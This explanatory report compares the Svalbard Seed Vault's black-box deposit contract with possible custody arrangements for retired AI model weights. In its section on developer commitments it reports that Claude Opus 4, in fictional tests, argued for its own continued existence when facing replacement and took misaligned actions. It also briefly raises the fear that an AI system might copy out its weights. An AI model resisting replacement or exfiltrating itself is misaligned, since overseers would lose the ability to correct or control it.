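# Black-box deposit at seed vaults and gene banks as a custody model for AI weights

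## What is a black-box deposit, and why compare it with storing AI weights?

In a black-box deposit, one institution stores sealed material with another without giving up ownership. The host may not open, use or pass on the material, and only the depositor may take it back. The best-known example is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a frozen store inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic, where 134 institutions keep spare samples of crop seeds.

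Companies that train AI models have a similar storage problem. They often withdraw a model within a year or two of releasing it. The model's weights, a large file of numbers, are expensive to produce, and the company usually treats them as a trade secret. Historians, researchers and some users would be sorry to lose them. So far the companies keep these files themselves, if they keep them at all. Little has been written about whether the seed vault's rules could work for weights, and much of the answer depends on questions of ownership that are easier to understand with seeds.

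### The arrangement at Svalbard

A gene bank stores living plant material, usually seeds, for breeders, researchers and farmers to use. Each distinct sample, such as the barley of a particular valley, is called an accession and has its own catalogue number. According to *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, an overview by Crop Trust, the international organisation that helps pay for the vault, there are more than 850 gene banks, and a single broken freezer can put decades of work at risk. A prudent gene bank therefore keeps some seed from its accessions at another site, as a safety duplicate.

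To send a black-box deposit to Svalbard, a gene bank generally seals the seeds in foil packets, about 500 to a sample, and boxes the packets. Staff at Longyearbyen airport scan the boxes to make sure they contain only seeds. NordGen, the joint gene bank of the Nordic countries, operates the vault. Its staff carry the boxes in, shelve them at −18 °C and update a public online register of the contents. Nobody works permanently on the site. Norway owns the vault, and depositors pay nothing for storage. According to NordGen's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ownership of the seeds does not pass to the host, and only the depositor can withdraw them.

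The Crop Trust likens this to a safe-deposit box, a comparison that helps separate three ideas that are often confused. Suppose a woman leaves a necklace in a box at her bank. The bank has *custody*, meaning that it physically keeps the box and has a duty to look after it. She has *control*, the power to decide whether anyone takes the necklace out or what they do with it. She also has *title*, which is legal ownership. While she is alive and solvent, she holds both control and title, and the difference hardly matters. When she dies, title passes to her heirs, who may not know that the box exists and cannot open it until they have satisfied the bank. The bank, which was only supposed to keep the box, then has to judge who has the right to open it. If nobody comes forward, the state may eventually take the contents as abandoned property.

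At Svalbard, the Norwegian state and NordGen have custody of the seeds, while the depositing gene bank keeps ownership and control. ICARDA, an agricultural research centre, lost the use of its gene bank near Aleppo in the Syrian war. It used that control between 2015 and 2019 to withdraw seeds from Svalbard and rebuild its collections in Lebanon and Morocco.

According to the Crop Trust, seeds deposited at Svalbard are required to come from established collections that already have a backup elsewhere and stay open to researchers and breeders at the original gene bank. Sealing the Svalbard copy therefore doesn't cut off their access. A breeder who wants the barley can ask the gene bank, which keeps the same barley in its own freezer.

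### What weights are, and what retirement does

A language model is a very long calculation. Software cuts the input text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic to get a probability for every possible next piece. The weights are the multipliers in those layers. They start out random, and during training an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. They are fixed once training stops. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly in a few hours, whereas a gene bank that wants more seed has to grow it.

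To run a model from its weights file, an engineer also needs the code that sets out the order of the layers, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces), a numerical library such as PyTorch in a version that still works, and chips with enough memory. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) also includes the training data among the things to preserve. A finished model can run without that data, but it would help a later researcher judge the model. A commercial chatbot usually has other parts too, such as standing instructions and filters, so restoring the weights alone would not quite restore the product that people remember.

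Companies use "deprecated" to mean different things. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says in *Model deprecations* that a "deprecated" model still works but has a withdrawal date, while requests to a "retired" model fail. Vale notes in *AI Model History is Being Lost* that OpenAI uses "deprecated" for models that are no longer available. For the purposes of storage, a retired model is one that its developer no longer offers for general use, whether or not the developer still has the weights.

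A programmer who depends on an old software library can keep using the old version, but every request to a hosted model fails from the day it is shut down. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4, for shutdown on a single day in October 2026, and that Google switched off its Gemini 2.0 Flash family that June. Scientists face the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 of which came out after Anthropic had retired it. Readers could not rerun that work on the same model through Anthropic's service.

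Models with open weights avoid this problem because the developer has published the file and anyone may keep it. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a collection of machine-written English and Czech for linguists. The project hurried to record the output of closed models while they were still running, and made little effort to sample open ones because it could archive those whole. It missed the original GPT-3 of 2020, which the paper calls "probably lost forever". That may well be right for outsiders, but retiring a model doesn't delete its file, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI still has a copy. Published weights can also be lost if everyone assumes that someone else has kept them. The programmer antirez has called for a deliberate effort to preserve them, arguing that large models hold a compressed and imperfect record of a web that is itself disappearing.

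### What developers have promised

The most specific undertaking is in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025). Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least the lifetime of the company. This does not cover models that Anthropic trained, tested and shelved. Anthropic does not define "significant", and it does not disclose where it keeps the files or how many copies it has. It could arrange for the weights to be kept after the company closes, but it names nobody to take them over.

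Anthropic gave four reasons for worrying about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers lose the chance to study old models beside new ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, and when the testers left it no other option, it took what Anthropic called concerning misaligned actions. The last reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. The practical case for keeping the weights does not depend on this moral one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* quotes the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who called two of the four reasons "bizarre science fiction" but was wholly in favour of archiving weights.

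Storing weights is also inexpensive. Anthropic explains that the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves, because each one ties up computing capacity, whereas stored weights need only disk space. *Proof of retention*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing everything needed to run a large model would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies, and that this is well under 0.1% of the cost of training. The percentage is right for any model that cost well over $10 million to train. However, the estimate covers only storage, not the guards, audits and legal work that an outside vault would require.

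Anthropic also promised to keep a report with the weights of each model it retires, including a record of an interview with the model about its development and use. The company promised to document any preferences that came up, but did not commit to acting on them. It had tried the procedure on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers about its retirement were broadly neutral and included a request for a standard interview process, which Anthropic then wrote.

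Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 and described what it had done the following month in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Paying subscribers could still use the model on claude.ai, and developers could apply for API access, which Anthropic said it meant to grant liberally. In its interview, Opus 3 had also expressed interest in sharing reflections outside the usual question-and-answer format. Anthropic suggested a blog and announced weekly essays for at least three months, which staff would review and post without editing. These arrangements were an exception. Retirement at Anthropic normally means that the public loses the model and the company keeps the weights, as The Decoder noted at the time.

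Anthropic said then that it was not committing to do the same for every model; access to Opus 3 is a trial. Between February and November 2026 it retired seven more models from its own platforms, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. On its deprecations page, the company still refers readers to its 2025 commitment to preserve models and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but gives no date.

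OpenAI's best-known statement on the subject is a farewell post that its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed to GPT-4 when the company withdrew the model from ChatGPT in 2025. In the post, which LatestLY reproduced, he said OpenAI would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive" and give them to historians in the future. This goes further than Anthropic's idea in one respect, because the weights would go to someone outside the company. But Altman did not say which historians would receive the drive, when they would get it, or what they could do with it, and a sentence on social media about one model is far from a policy. Users have pressed OpenAI harder about access than about storage. After an outcry in August 2025, the company brought back GPT-4o, which it had just replaced with GPT-5. In January 2026 it again announced the model's retirement from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI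 Model Lifecycles* (2026) draws on that notice and several others in its account of the users' "Keep4o" movement.

For Google, Meta and xAI the evidence is indirect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, judged in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories. That is one well-informed reader's impression, and a company can keep its files without announcing it. Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, and xAI retired Grok 3 in May 2026. The survival of the Llama models whose weights Meta published no longer depends on Meta.

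### Keeping a copy and depositing one

Anthropic's and Altman's promises each commit a company only to keeping its own property. In the safe-deposit comparison, the woman has put the necklace in a drawer at home and told the neighbours that she will not throw it away. The company has title, control and custody. This keeps trade secrets inside the company and gives thieves no second building to break into. But one bankruptcy or change of policy could affect every copy at once, unless the company has made arrangements that it has not described.

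It also leaves outsiders with nothing to inspect. *Proof of retention* points out that a laboratory could delete a retired model and no one would know. It proposes that the developer keep the weights, register a cryptographic fingerprint of them, and regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still holds the matching file. The proposal presents this as strictly safer than escrow, in which a third party holds something and hands it over when agreed conditions occur, because escrow creates another copy and the proof does not. That seems correct for the risk of theft, but the proof doesn't protect the weights if the company is lost. The public would know something had gone wrong when the proofs stopped, but could not recover the weights from them.

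Mowshowitz thought it practical for Anthropic to arrange for a third party to take over the weights if the company came to an end, and to hold them until it was safe to release them. He quotes Janus, a pseudonymous writer on the behaviour of language models, who suggested that a laboratory unwilling to pay for running old models could delegate the work to a trusted third party. Running the models would be a much larger handover than a black-box deposit, because the third party would need access to the weights, whereas the host at Svalbard only stores the seeds in their unopened boxes.

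Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have bound itself with the promise, though he grants that its reasons add up to a considerable case. He imagines a developer discovering that a model already in use for some time is extremely good at, say, designing biological weapons. In his view, the developer should then be free to destroy the weights, because a thief might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. A Svalbard-style deposit would preserve that freedom, since the owner could always take the box back and destroy it. Someone who distrusts the owner would consider that a defect.

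### Who has made the comparison

The idea of storing software near the seed vault is older than the concern about retired AI models. In 2017 the Norwegian company Piql opened the Arctic World Archive, a data vault in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, where it stores records on reels of film. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service on which programmers share code, put a copy of the world's open-source software there, and the World Economic Forum's *This secret vault stores humanity’s most valuable knowledge* (2019) introduced the code as a neighbour of the seed vault. By early 2025 the archive held more than 100 deposits from over 30 countries (Marketplace, 2025), and later that year it became an independent foundation. The Arctic World Archive describes its mission as keeping the world's memory "freely accessible to all". That suits open-source code, which anyone may already copy, but a company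 depositing secret weights would want to keep others from accessing them.

Yuin Labs' *Epistemic Svalbard* (2026), a self-published essay written with Claude's help, explicitly compares the seed vault with the preservation of AI. It warns that developers may learn to edit models so precisely that they can remove a line of criticism without leaving a trace. It proposes a timestamped archive of what today's models write, which later readers could use to measure any narrowing in what models say. The essay concedes that no one can rebuild a model from its old answers the way a gardener can grow a plant from a stored seed. That concession is probably its most useful point. The weights are the part of a model that corresponds to a seed, and the essay contains no scheme for storing them.

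A commenter on a repost of *On model weight preservation* answered Haggstrom's worry by suggesting that developers keep dangerous models offline and in isolation, the way laboratories keep smallpox. A smallpox store is cold, guarded and closed to visitors, like a seed vault, but its main purpose is to stop the contents from getting out. Weights may need protection both from being lost and from getting out.

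Academics have written very little about any of this. In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, a short article in *Nature Communications*, Johnson and Obradovich (2024) called for ways of retiring commercial models that would balance the developer's interest in restricting access against the value of preserving the technology and studying it across versions. Vale, who considers the subject under-analysed, found theirs the only notable discussion. He reports that they raised the possibility of a public body or third party hosting old models, and he doubts that demand would ever cover the cost. A reader of Vale's essay suggested a charitable foundation instead. These proposals would give people access to old models, which costs far more than keeping a sealed file, so Vale's objection about cost is much weaker against a black-box deposit.

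The nearest thing to an outside archive of models is in Switzerland. In May 2026 the Internet Archive, the American non-profit that preserves web pages, announced a sister foundation in St. Gallen. The foundation and the University of St. Gallen aim to "begin archiving AI models", according to the announcement reposted in *Internet Archive Switzerland* (Pam, 2026). heise online's *Humanity's Memory* reports that they want to archive the models themselves as well as their output. The announcement does not mention any developer agreeing to hand over closed weights. Developers would probably be reluctant to do so, because the Internet Archive was founded to provide universal access to knowledge, and a company that guards its weights would want a host without that aim.

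The Svalbard rules are attractive on paper because they separate custody from control. An owner can store a box in someone else's vault without relying on the host to read, share or even understand its contents. But gene banks accept those rules while keeping their own collections open to breeders, and a retired model usually has no open collection behind it. A split that suits a public seed collection may not suit a company's secret file, and it is unclear whom it would protect there besides the company. The rule that only the depositor may open the box also assumes that the depositor will still exist. Gene banks are mostly public or international bodies, but AI developers are companies, which can fail, merge or sell their assets. Someone would then have to decide who, if anyone, may collect the weights.

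## What do the owner and the host promise each other at Svalbard?

Every depositing gene bank signs the same standard contract with Norway, which is twelve pages long including the packing instructions. It sets out the black-box rules and the conditions on which Norway accepts seeds. Norway can leave the arrangement more easily than the word "vault" suggests, and it has few ways to check what a gene bank has put in its boxes. Governments had fallen out badly over seeds before Norway made its offer, which helps explain why gene banks accept these terms.

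### Why the host takes no rights in the seeds

From about the late 1980s, many governments stopped letting samples of their crops leave the country. They feared biopiracy, in which a foreign company takes a sample, breeds something from it, patents the result and owes nothing to the country the seed came from. Some important gene banks, with tens of thousands of unique varieties, went years without sending any samples abroad. Governments hesitated even to store backup samples in foreign freezers. Meanwhile, many national gene banks were short of money, and some of their seeds died.

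A foreign vault that acquired any right in the seeds would have attracted few deposits. Because depositors kept title, a government could send seeds to Svalbard without first settling who should profit from them. Keeping the boxes sealed also encouraged deposits. If the host opened them, even just to test whether the seeds were alive, a suspicious depositor might wonder what else it was doing.

The Nordic Gene Bank, which later became part of NordGen, first stored seeds on Svalbard in 1984, when it put spare samples in a steel container in a disused part of a coal mine near Longyearbyen. *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (Asdal, 2025) reports that the permafrost kept them between −3 and −4 °C with no cooling equipment and hardly any supervision, and that the container eventually held about 13,000 samples. Nobody had to ask who could open it, because the gene bank was storing its own seeds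 and the mining company only let it use the space.

Norway first offered to host an international version in the late 1980s. Noragric and Nordic Gene Bank's *Study to Assess the Feasibility of Establishing a Svalbard Arctic Seed Depository* (2004) gives four reasons why the offer failed. Governments were still arguing over the legal status of crop samples at FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture organisation. The proposed store would have stayed at about −3.5 °C, but the international standard was −18 °C or colder. Some people thought Svalbard might be exposed to military action during the Cold War. Nobody had set aside money to run the store. Scientists had been keen, and a survey of 750 of them found considerable interest among those who held collections.

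By 2004 the first and last of these problems had eased. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which governments adopted in 2001, came into force in 2004 and set common terms for sharing samples of many crops. The Crop Trust, then called the Global Crop Diversity Trust, was building an endowment to pay for long-term storage. Because the Treaty covered sharing, the vault did not need its own terms for it.

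### What the 2004 study proposed

Norway's ministries of foreign affairs and agriculture commissioned the study from a committee of four. Cary Fowler, a specialist in crop diversity at the Agricultural University of Norway, chaired it. Another member ran the Nordic Gene Bank, a third ran the American national seed store, and the fourth was an engineer. Geoffrey Hawtin of the Crop Trust attended as an observer. The likely operator, a likely depositor and a likely funder were therefore all represented, which may help explain why the committee found no serious obstacle.

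The study proposed to store seeds "under 'black box' arrangements". The same paragraph says that Norway would have to exempt the seeds from its quarantine rules on imported plants. The study does not connect the two points, but Norway could presumably grant that exemption more easily if the seeds stayed sealed in their foil, so the seal may have suited Norway as well as the depositors.

To decide how big the vault should be, the committee wrote out a formula:

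N = H × (A × B × C × D × E × F + G)

N is the number of samples to store and A is the number in all the world's gene banks. The next five letters are fractions that reduce A: the share that survives as dry frozen seed (B), the share that is unique (C), the share that the holders will make available on the Treaty's terms (D), the share that they will place in any safety store (E), and the share that they will send to Svalbard rather than somewhere else (F). G allows for new collecting. H is 1 if the vault discards old seed when fresh seed arrives and 2 if it keeps both. The committee admitted that it could not fill in most of these numbers and settled on room for two to three million samples. Three of the five fractions (D, E and F) measure the owners' willingness. If owners distrusted the host, E and F would fall, and Norway's vault would hold little seed.

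The committee estimated the building cost at NOK 17.2 million and advised the government to allow 20 million. It proposed that Norway offer the space without warranty or liability for losses, but Norway accepted a little liability. The committee also wanted a high-level international council to oversee operations, and suggested that it might hire the operator. The council became an advisory body instead.

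Norway took the offer to an FAO commission in Rome later in 2004, built the vault in 2007 and opened it on 26 February 2008. By Asdal's count, 19 gene banks deposited 237,106 samples on the first day.

### What the depositor promises

The standard contract is the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement Between the Depositor and the Royal Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture*, revised on 28 January 2013. NordGen signs it for the Ministry. According to NordGen's *10 year technical and financial report 2007* (2017) on the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, the vault's advisers asked for clearer wording in 2011 and later judged the new text no different in substance but "less vulnerable to political misinterpretation".

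Even this modest contract can be hard to sign. At the end of 2013 the United States had 69,307 samples in the vault but had not signed the contract, because of what NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2013* calls legal hurdles. Norway treated those boxes as if the contract covered them, but said it would accept no more until the United States signed. The United States did so in January 2015.

Under Article 3.1, the depositor may send only samples that, as far as it knows, matter for food security and are not already at Svalbard. The article requires a backup elsewhere, so Svalbard normally receives a third set. It also requires open access to the seeds outside the vault, in compliance with national law and the relevant treaties. NordGen adds in its guidance to depositors that the gene bank should be able to grow fresh seed when its stock runs down.

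According to FAO's *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, the vault also accepts only seeds that fall under the Treaty's sharing arrangements or that originated in the depositor's own country. The contract doesn't state this limit and refers only generally to laws and treaties. But the limit is consistent with the old fear of biopiracy, since it prevents a gene bank from using the vault to store another country's seeds that it has no agreed right to share.

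Under Article 3.1.2, the Ministry or NordGen may waive any of these conditions in writing. In the first ten years they never excused a depositor from keeping a duplicate elsewhere, but they were more flexible about the rule on food. In 2015 Norwegian and Finnish institutes deposited 215 samples of forest-tree seed during a visit by three Nordic ministers, and Norway gave Myanmar space for endangered wild orchids as a diplomatic gift. The host normally publishes what it holds, but according to NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025*, the orchids and some wild plants from Svalbard do not appear in the public part of the vault's register.

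The agreement between the vault's three partners allows private collections as well as public ones. In 2016, Temasek Life Sciences in Singapore became the first company to join, with its government's cooperation. According to NordGen's 2025 figures, only seven of the vault's nearly 1.4 million samples are private deposits. So few deposits provide little evidence of how the vault would deal with a company that wanted to guard something valuable.

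The remaining duties are mostly clerical. Article 3.2 makes the depositor responsible for an accurate inventory, plant-health certificates and proper packing. The depositor also pays for packing and shipping unless someone else agrees to, as the Crop Trust has for many poorer gene banks.

If a gene bank deposits boxes and later stops giving seed to breeders, the Ministry could argue that the depositor is no longer complying and end the deposit under Article 4.4. The contract does not make clear whether the access condition applies for as long as the boxes stay or only on the day they arrive. Either way, the only penalty available to Norway would be to send the seeds home. That would remove a backup without helping the breeders who had lost access, because Norway could not open the boxes for them.

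### What Norway promises

Under Article 4.1, Norway's main duty is to keep the material in permafrost conditions, with extra refrigeration, to the international standard for long-term seed storage. The Ministry pays for storage and tells the depositor where its boxes are. The packets stay sealed inside sealed boxes unless the depositor agrees otherwise.

If customs officers or "other authorities" open a box for inspection, the contract requires the Ministry to notify the depositor, report any damage, try to repair it, and get the depositor's agreement before repacking anything. Staff must destroy spilled seeds. The ban on opening boxes therefore applies to the Ministry and NordGen, but if another state authority inspects a box, the depositor only gets a notice. Such an inspection hardly matters for seeds that breeders can get elsewhere, but it would matter for a trade secret.

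Under Article 5.1, depositing seeds has "no effect whatsoever" on any property rights in them, and in particular conveys none to NordGen or the Ministry. The contract does not declare the depositor to be the owner, and it leaves everyone's rights, and any disputes about them, as they were. *Purpose, operations and organisation*, on the vault's website, goes further and describes the seeds as "indisputably owned by the depositing gene bank". The contract's narrower wording is useful for the international research centres, which account for about 55% of the samples and hold their collections in trust for FAO, because they can deposit seeds without having to show that they own them outright.

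Under Article 4.1.2, Norway may hand the boxes to the original depositor, to its successor in title (the body that has lawfully taken over ownership), or to anyone the depositor names. So a gene bank whose building had burned down could have its seeds sent straight to a colleague abroad. The contract does not specify how Norway should recognise a successor, which matters if the depositor has vanished.

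The depositor named in the contract is sometimes a different institution from the one that collected the seeds. Two Zimbabwean organisations have sent seeds under the agreement of the southern African regional gene bank. As the contract is worded, the regional bank would have to ask for the seeds back.

Under Article 3.3, the depositor may withdraw some or all of its material at any time, without giving a reason, by sending written notice that lists the boxes it wants. The Ministry has up to a year to return them. The depositor pays for packing and shipping and deals with the export and import rules.

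Here the contract departs from the 2004 plan. Noragric and Nordic Gene Bank described retrieval "only" as "a last resort", for material that had become unavailable from every other source. Fowler's committee expected requests to be rare and thought the operator might open the vault for them about once a year. If the contract had included the last-resort condition, a gene bank would have had to show that every other copy, including its own, was gone, and the Ministry would have had to decide whether to believe it. The owner's control would then have depended on the host's judgement in the kind of emergency the vault exists for. Under the actual contract, the expense and the wait discourage casual requests, and the owner decides what counts as an emergency. In 2014 NordGen used this freedom to withdraw three of its own barley samples simply to grow fresh seed.

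The owner may also choose to have the seeds destroyed. Under Article 3.3.6, if the owner no longer wants the seeds stored and does not want them back, it tells the Ministry, which disposes of them under the vault's operating rules. The contract does not require the Ministry to ask whether any other copy survives, or to offer the seeds to someone else first.

Norway also disclaims responsibility for whether the seeds are still alive. It keeps the boxes at the right temperature, while the depositor tests germination and grows replacements. This division of responsibility appears in both Articles 4.1 and 4.2, and it is probably the biggest difference between the vault and an ordinary gene bank.

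### How far is the storage guaranteed?

Asdal, who coordinates the vault for NordGen, writes that the Norwegian government "guarantees its continuous long-term management and conservation of the seeds". The contract provides several ways for the storage to end:

| Route | Who may use it | Notice | Who pays for the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal (3.3) | Depositor, for any reason | Written; boxes back within a year | Depositor |
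| Disposal (3.3.6) | Depositor, for any reason | Written | No return |
| Breach of terms (4.4.1) | Ministry | None specified | Ministry |
| Change of policy (4.4.2) | Ministry | One year, in writing | Ministry |
| Non-renewal (5.4.1) | Either side, for any reason | Six months before a ten-year term ends | Not specified |
| Mutual agreement (5.4.2) | Both sides together | As agreed | Not specified |

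The Ministry may use the policy route when a change in the vault's policy, or in the government's policy towards the vault, requires it. Norway sets both policies, so it can meet this condition by its own decision. A future government that lost interest in the vault could lawfully give all depositors a year to make other arrangements.

Declining to renew is even easier, since Norway would need no reason. Each contract runs for ten years from its signature and renews automatically unless one side objects at least six months before the term ends. Norway could not empty the vault all at once this way, because the terms end on different dates. But most of the big international centres signed in 2007 or 2008, so if the same ten-year term has applied throughout, their next renewals fall in 2027 and 2028.

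Under Article 4.3, Norway can also refuse new samples if the depositor has broken the terms or if events outside the Ministry's control prevent it from taking them. Norway reserves the right to give priority to crop seeds that others can obtain.

A depositor would also recover little if something went wrong. Under Article 6, the Ministry is liable only for damage that its own side causes by negligence or misconduct, and it owes only the cost of packing and shipping new samples. If a careless technician ruined a box of 400 samples, Norway would pay for new foil, a new box and the courier, but the gene bank would have to pay for sowing, isolating and harvesting 400 lines of wheat or maize, which is most of the expense. If the gene bank's own freezer had failed by then, it might have no seed left to sow.

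A depositor with a dispute would first have to negotiate and then, under Article 7, go to arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Norwegian law governs the contract. If the depositor won, only a Norwegian court could enforce the award against the Ministry. The contract creates no rights under international law, so a government could not use it to turn a dispute over its boxes into a claim between states.

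The contract therefore gives depositors less than a "guarantee". They get a free service that the host can end with notice, and the right to get their property back. Asdal's claim makes more sense as a description of politics. The Treaty's governing body endorsed the vault in 2007, and FAO notes that Norway reports to it every two years. If Norway stopped storing the seeds, it would have to explain why to that body. Norway has also spent money to protect the vault. After heavy rain sent water into the entrance tunnel in October 2016, Norway built a new watertight tunnel, although the water had not reached the seeds.

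Gene banks can accept a weak promise because the vault is their second backup. If Norway closed it, a depositor that had followed the rules would still have its working collection and a duplicate elsewhere. The danger is greatest for a gene bank that has already lost both, and a year may not be long enough for it to find another freezer.

### Who runs the vault and who pays

Statsbygg, the Norwegian state agency that looks after government buildings, holds the property and leases it to the Ministry of Agriculture and Food, which is responsible for the whole operation. Statsbygg also monitors the temperature and repairs the tunnel. The Crop Trust pays part of NordGen's costs.

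The Ministry, NordGen and the Crop Trust work under a separate three-party agreement. The first agreement, signed in March 2007, ran for ten years. The second took effect on 1 July 2017, also for ten years, so it expires in mid-2027. According to TED's *External evaluation of Svalbard global seed vault* (2026), a notice on the European Union's procurement site, the Ministry has hired the consultancy Agenda Kaupang to review the vault's management, operation and financing before the next period, 2027 to 2037. The firm must deliver its report by 1 November 2026.

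NordGen spent SEK 3.78 million (about €350,000) on the vault in 2025, or roughly 25 euro cents per sample. The Ministry contributed SEK 1.73 million, the Crop Trust SEK 1.57 million and NordGen itself about SEK 115,000, and the rest came from reserves. Hawtin gave a similar figure, about $300,000 a year, in a Crop Trust (2024) press release.

These figures are low, but they leave out much of the cost. NordGen's accounts do not cover the building, which the Ministry pays for through Statsbygg, and depositors or their sponsors pay to grow, dry, pack and ship the seeds. NordGen's own work is mostly office work. In 2025 it spent about SEK 760,000 on handling seeds and liaising with depositors, and SEK 680,000 on the international panel that advises the vault.

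The panel is a reduced form of the council that the 2004 study proposed. Its members come from gene banks and other interested bodies, and the chair of the Treaty's governing body presides. The Ministry appoints the members, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's ten-year report. In February 2025 they inspected the vault, reviewed its security and called the handling of the boxes exemplary. But they cannot give the Ministry orders. Fowler, who chaired an earlier version of the panel, reminded its members at their 2013 meeting that they were there to advise and not to manage. He also hoped they would be the outside world's "eyes and ears". The panel gives outsiders a regular look inside the vault, but depositors cannot use it to overturn a decision they dislike.

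### What the host can check from outside the box

At least six weeks before shipment, the gene bank sends NordGen a list with each sample's accession number, species, country of origin, number of seeds and harvest date. NordGen's database picks out typing errors and missing entries, and can also detect when a gene bank sends the same accession twice. It cannot reliably detect when two gene banks send the same variety, because each uses its own numbering. Once the list is in order, NordGen supplies a Norwegian import permit and the gene bank can ship the boxes.

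Screening and labelling the boxes does not require breaking their seals. After the airport X-ray, NordGen labels the boxes and sends the depositor a photograph of them. It has also begun attaching strips of nanofilm printed with the sample data in tiny type, in case the databases and the paper lists inside the boxes do not last as long as the seeds.

An X-ray can show that a packet holds seeds, but not whether they are the right barley or will grow. For that the host relies on the depositor, which keeps seed from the same harvest at home and tests it from time to time. Svalbard is at least as cold as most gene banks, so if the home seeds sprout, the ones in the vault should too. But a gene bank that loses its home collection also loses its test samples, so it will learn the state of its Svalbard seeds only when it plants them.

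Depositors can send separate boxes of test seed, which they may recall without disturbing the main deposit, and nine gene banks have done so. NordGen has also set up a hundred-year experiment with fourteen crops. Every ten years from 2030, staff will remove a batch to test how well it germinates. The tests will show how these crops age in the vault, but not whether a particular gene bank deposited seed that was already dead.

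Fowler told the advisers in 2013 that when the Crop Trust paid gene banks to regrow collections that experts considered unique, many samples turned out to be dead and many others were not unique. Those samples came from the gene banks' own holdings, and the project replaced what it could before sending anything to Svalbard. A gene bank that had not regrown its samples first could have sent sealed packets of dead seed without NordGen noticing.

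People have found smaller mistakes when they had a reason to look inside the boxes. In 2025 a box from ICRISAT, an international crop institute in India, broke while the courier had it, and the courier moved the packets into a cardboard box. NordGen and ICRISAT checked the packets and found four samples missing, which ICRISAT agreed to replace. In 2023 NordGen reviewed its own deposits and found that twelve samples on the register were not in the boxes. NordGen could check those boxes whenever it liked because it owned the seeds, but it would have to ask another gene bank before checking that bank's boxes.

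## Has black-box deposit worked for gene banks?

Black-box deposit has worked for the one gene bank that lost its site and asked for its seeds back. ICARDA withdrew everything it had stored at Svalbard, regrew it in Lebanon and Morocco, and now has more samples in the vault than it took out. But ICARDA survived the Syrian war as a working organisation, with trained staff and two countries willing to take them in. Almost none of the other depositors have ever asked for seeds back, and keeping their samples alive depends on work that the host can't do.

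### Who has sent seeds

At the end of 2025, the vault held 1,378,238 samples from 131 institutions, by NordGen's count. Ten more had signed the contract but not yet sent anything. In June 2026 the total passed 1.4 million, according to Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026), and first deposits from Burkina Faso and Niger brought the number of institutions to 134. The vault has room for 4.5 million samples, so it is a little under a third full.

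International research centres own 763,212 of the samples in the 2025 count. National gene banks and universities own 556,535, regional gene banks 47,443 and non-governmental organisations 11,041. The remaining seven are the private deposit from Temasek in Singapore. Sveaskog, a Swedish state-owned forestry company, sent eight samples in 2025, but NordGen evidently doesn't class it as private.

Five depositors account for just over half of the seeds: the United States and the international centres for maize and wheat, rice, the semi-arid tropics, and dry areas (ICARDA). France's agricultural research institute has only two samples in the vault.

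Some holders of large seed collections have not taken part. Westengen, Jeppson and Guarino (2013), in *Global Ex-Situ Crop Diversity Conservation and the Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, noted that the non-participants included Japan's national gene bank and China, which has one of the world's four largest national collections. NordGen's list for 2025 still has no institution from mainland China, and its only Japanese depositor is Okayama University. Other gene banks want to take part but can't afford to grow, pack and ship the seed. NordGen credits much of the recent growth, 38 new depositors in three years, to projects that paid these costs.

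### How ICARDA lost its gene bank

ICARDA, which works on crops for dry regions, had its headquarters and gene bank at Tel Hadya, about 20 miles south of Aleppo. The collection now holds around 150,000 samples from more than 90 countries, including many wild relatives of wheat, barley and lentils from the region where people first farmed those crops.

ICARDA began sending duplicates to Svalbard in 2008, three years before the war in Syria, following the usual advice to keep a copy somewhere else. Ola Westengen, who coordinated the vault's operations at the time of the rescue, told Mongabay that Syria still seemed secure and stable when the Arab Spring began (*Through war, wildfire and pandemic, the world's seed vaults hold strong*, 2020), so ICARDA is very unlikely to have been preparing for war.

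ICARDA moved its headquarters out of Syria soon after the fighting started. Some of its staff stayed with the gene bank to try to save the collection, according to a Crop Trust statement quoted by Common Dreams (2015). A Croatian news report, N1's *Trezor sudnjeg dana skriven u planini iznad Arktika*, adds that the rebels who controlled the area let the gene bank keep running on its diesel generator because the generator was useful to them too. N1 also reports that ICARDA sent more than 14,000 further samples to Svalbard between 2012 and 2014. Westengen denied that anyone had smuggled them, telling Mongabay that "everything was by the book."

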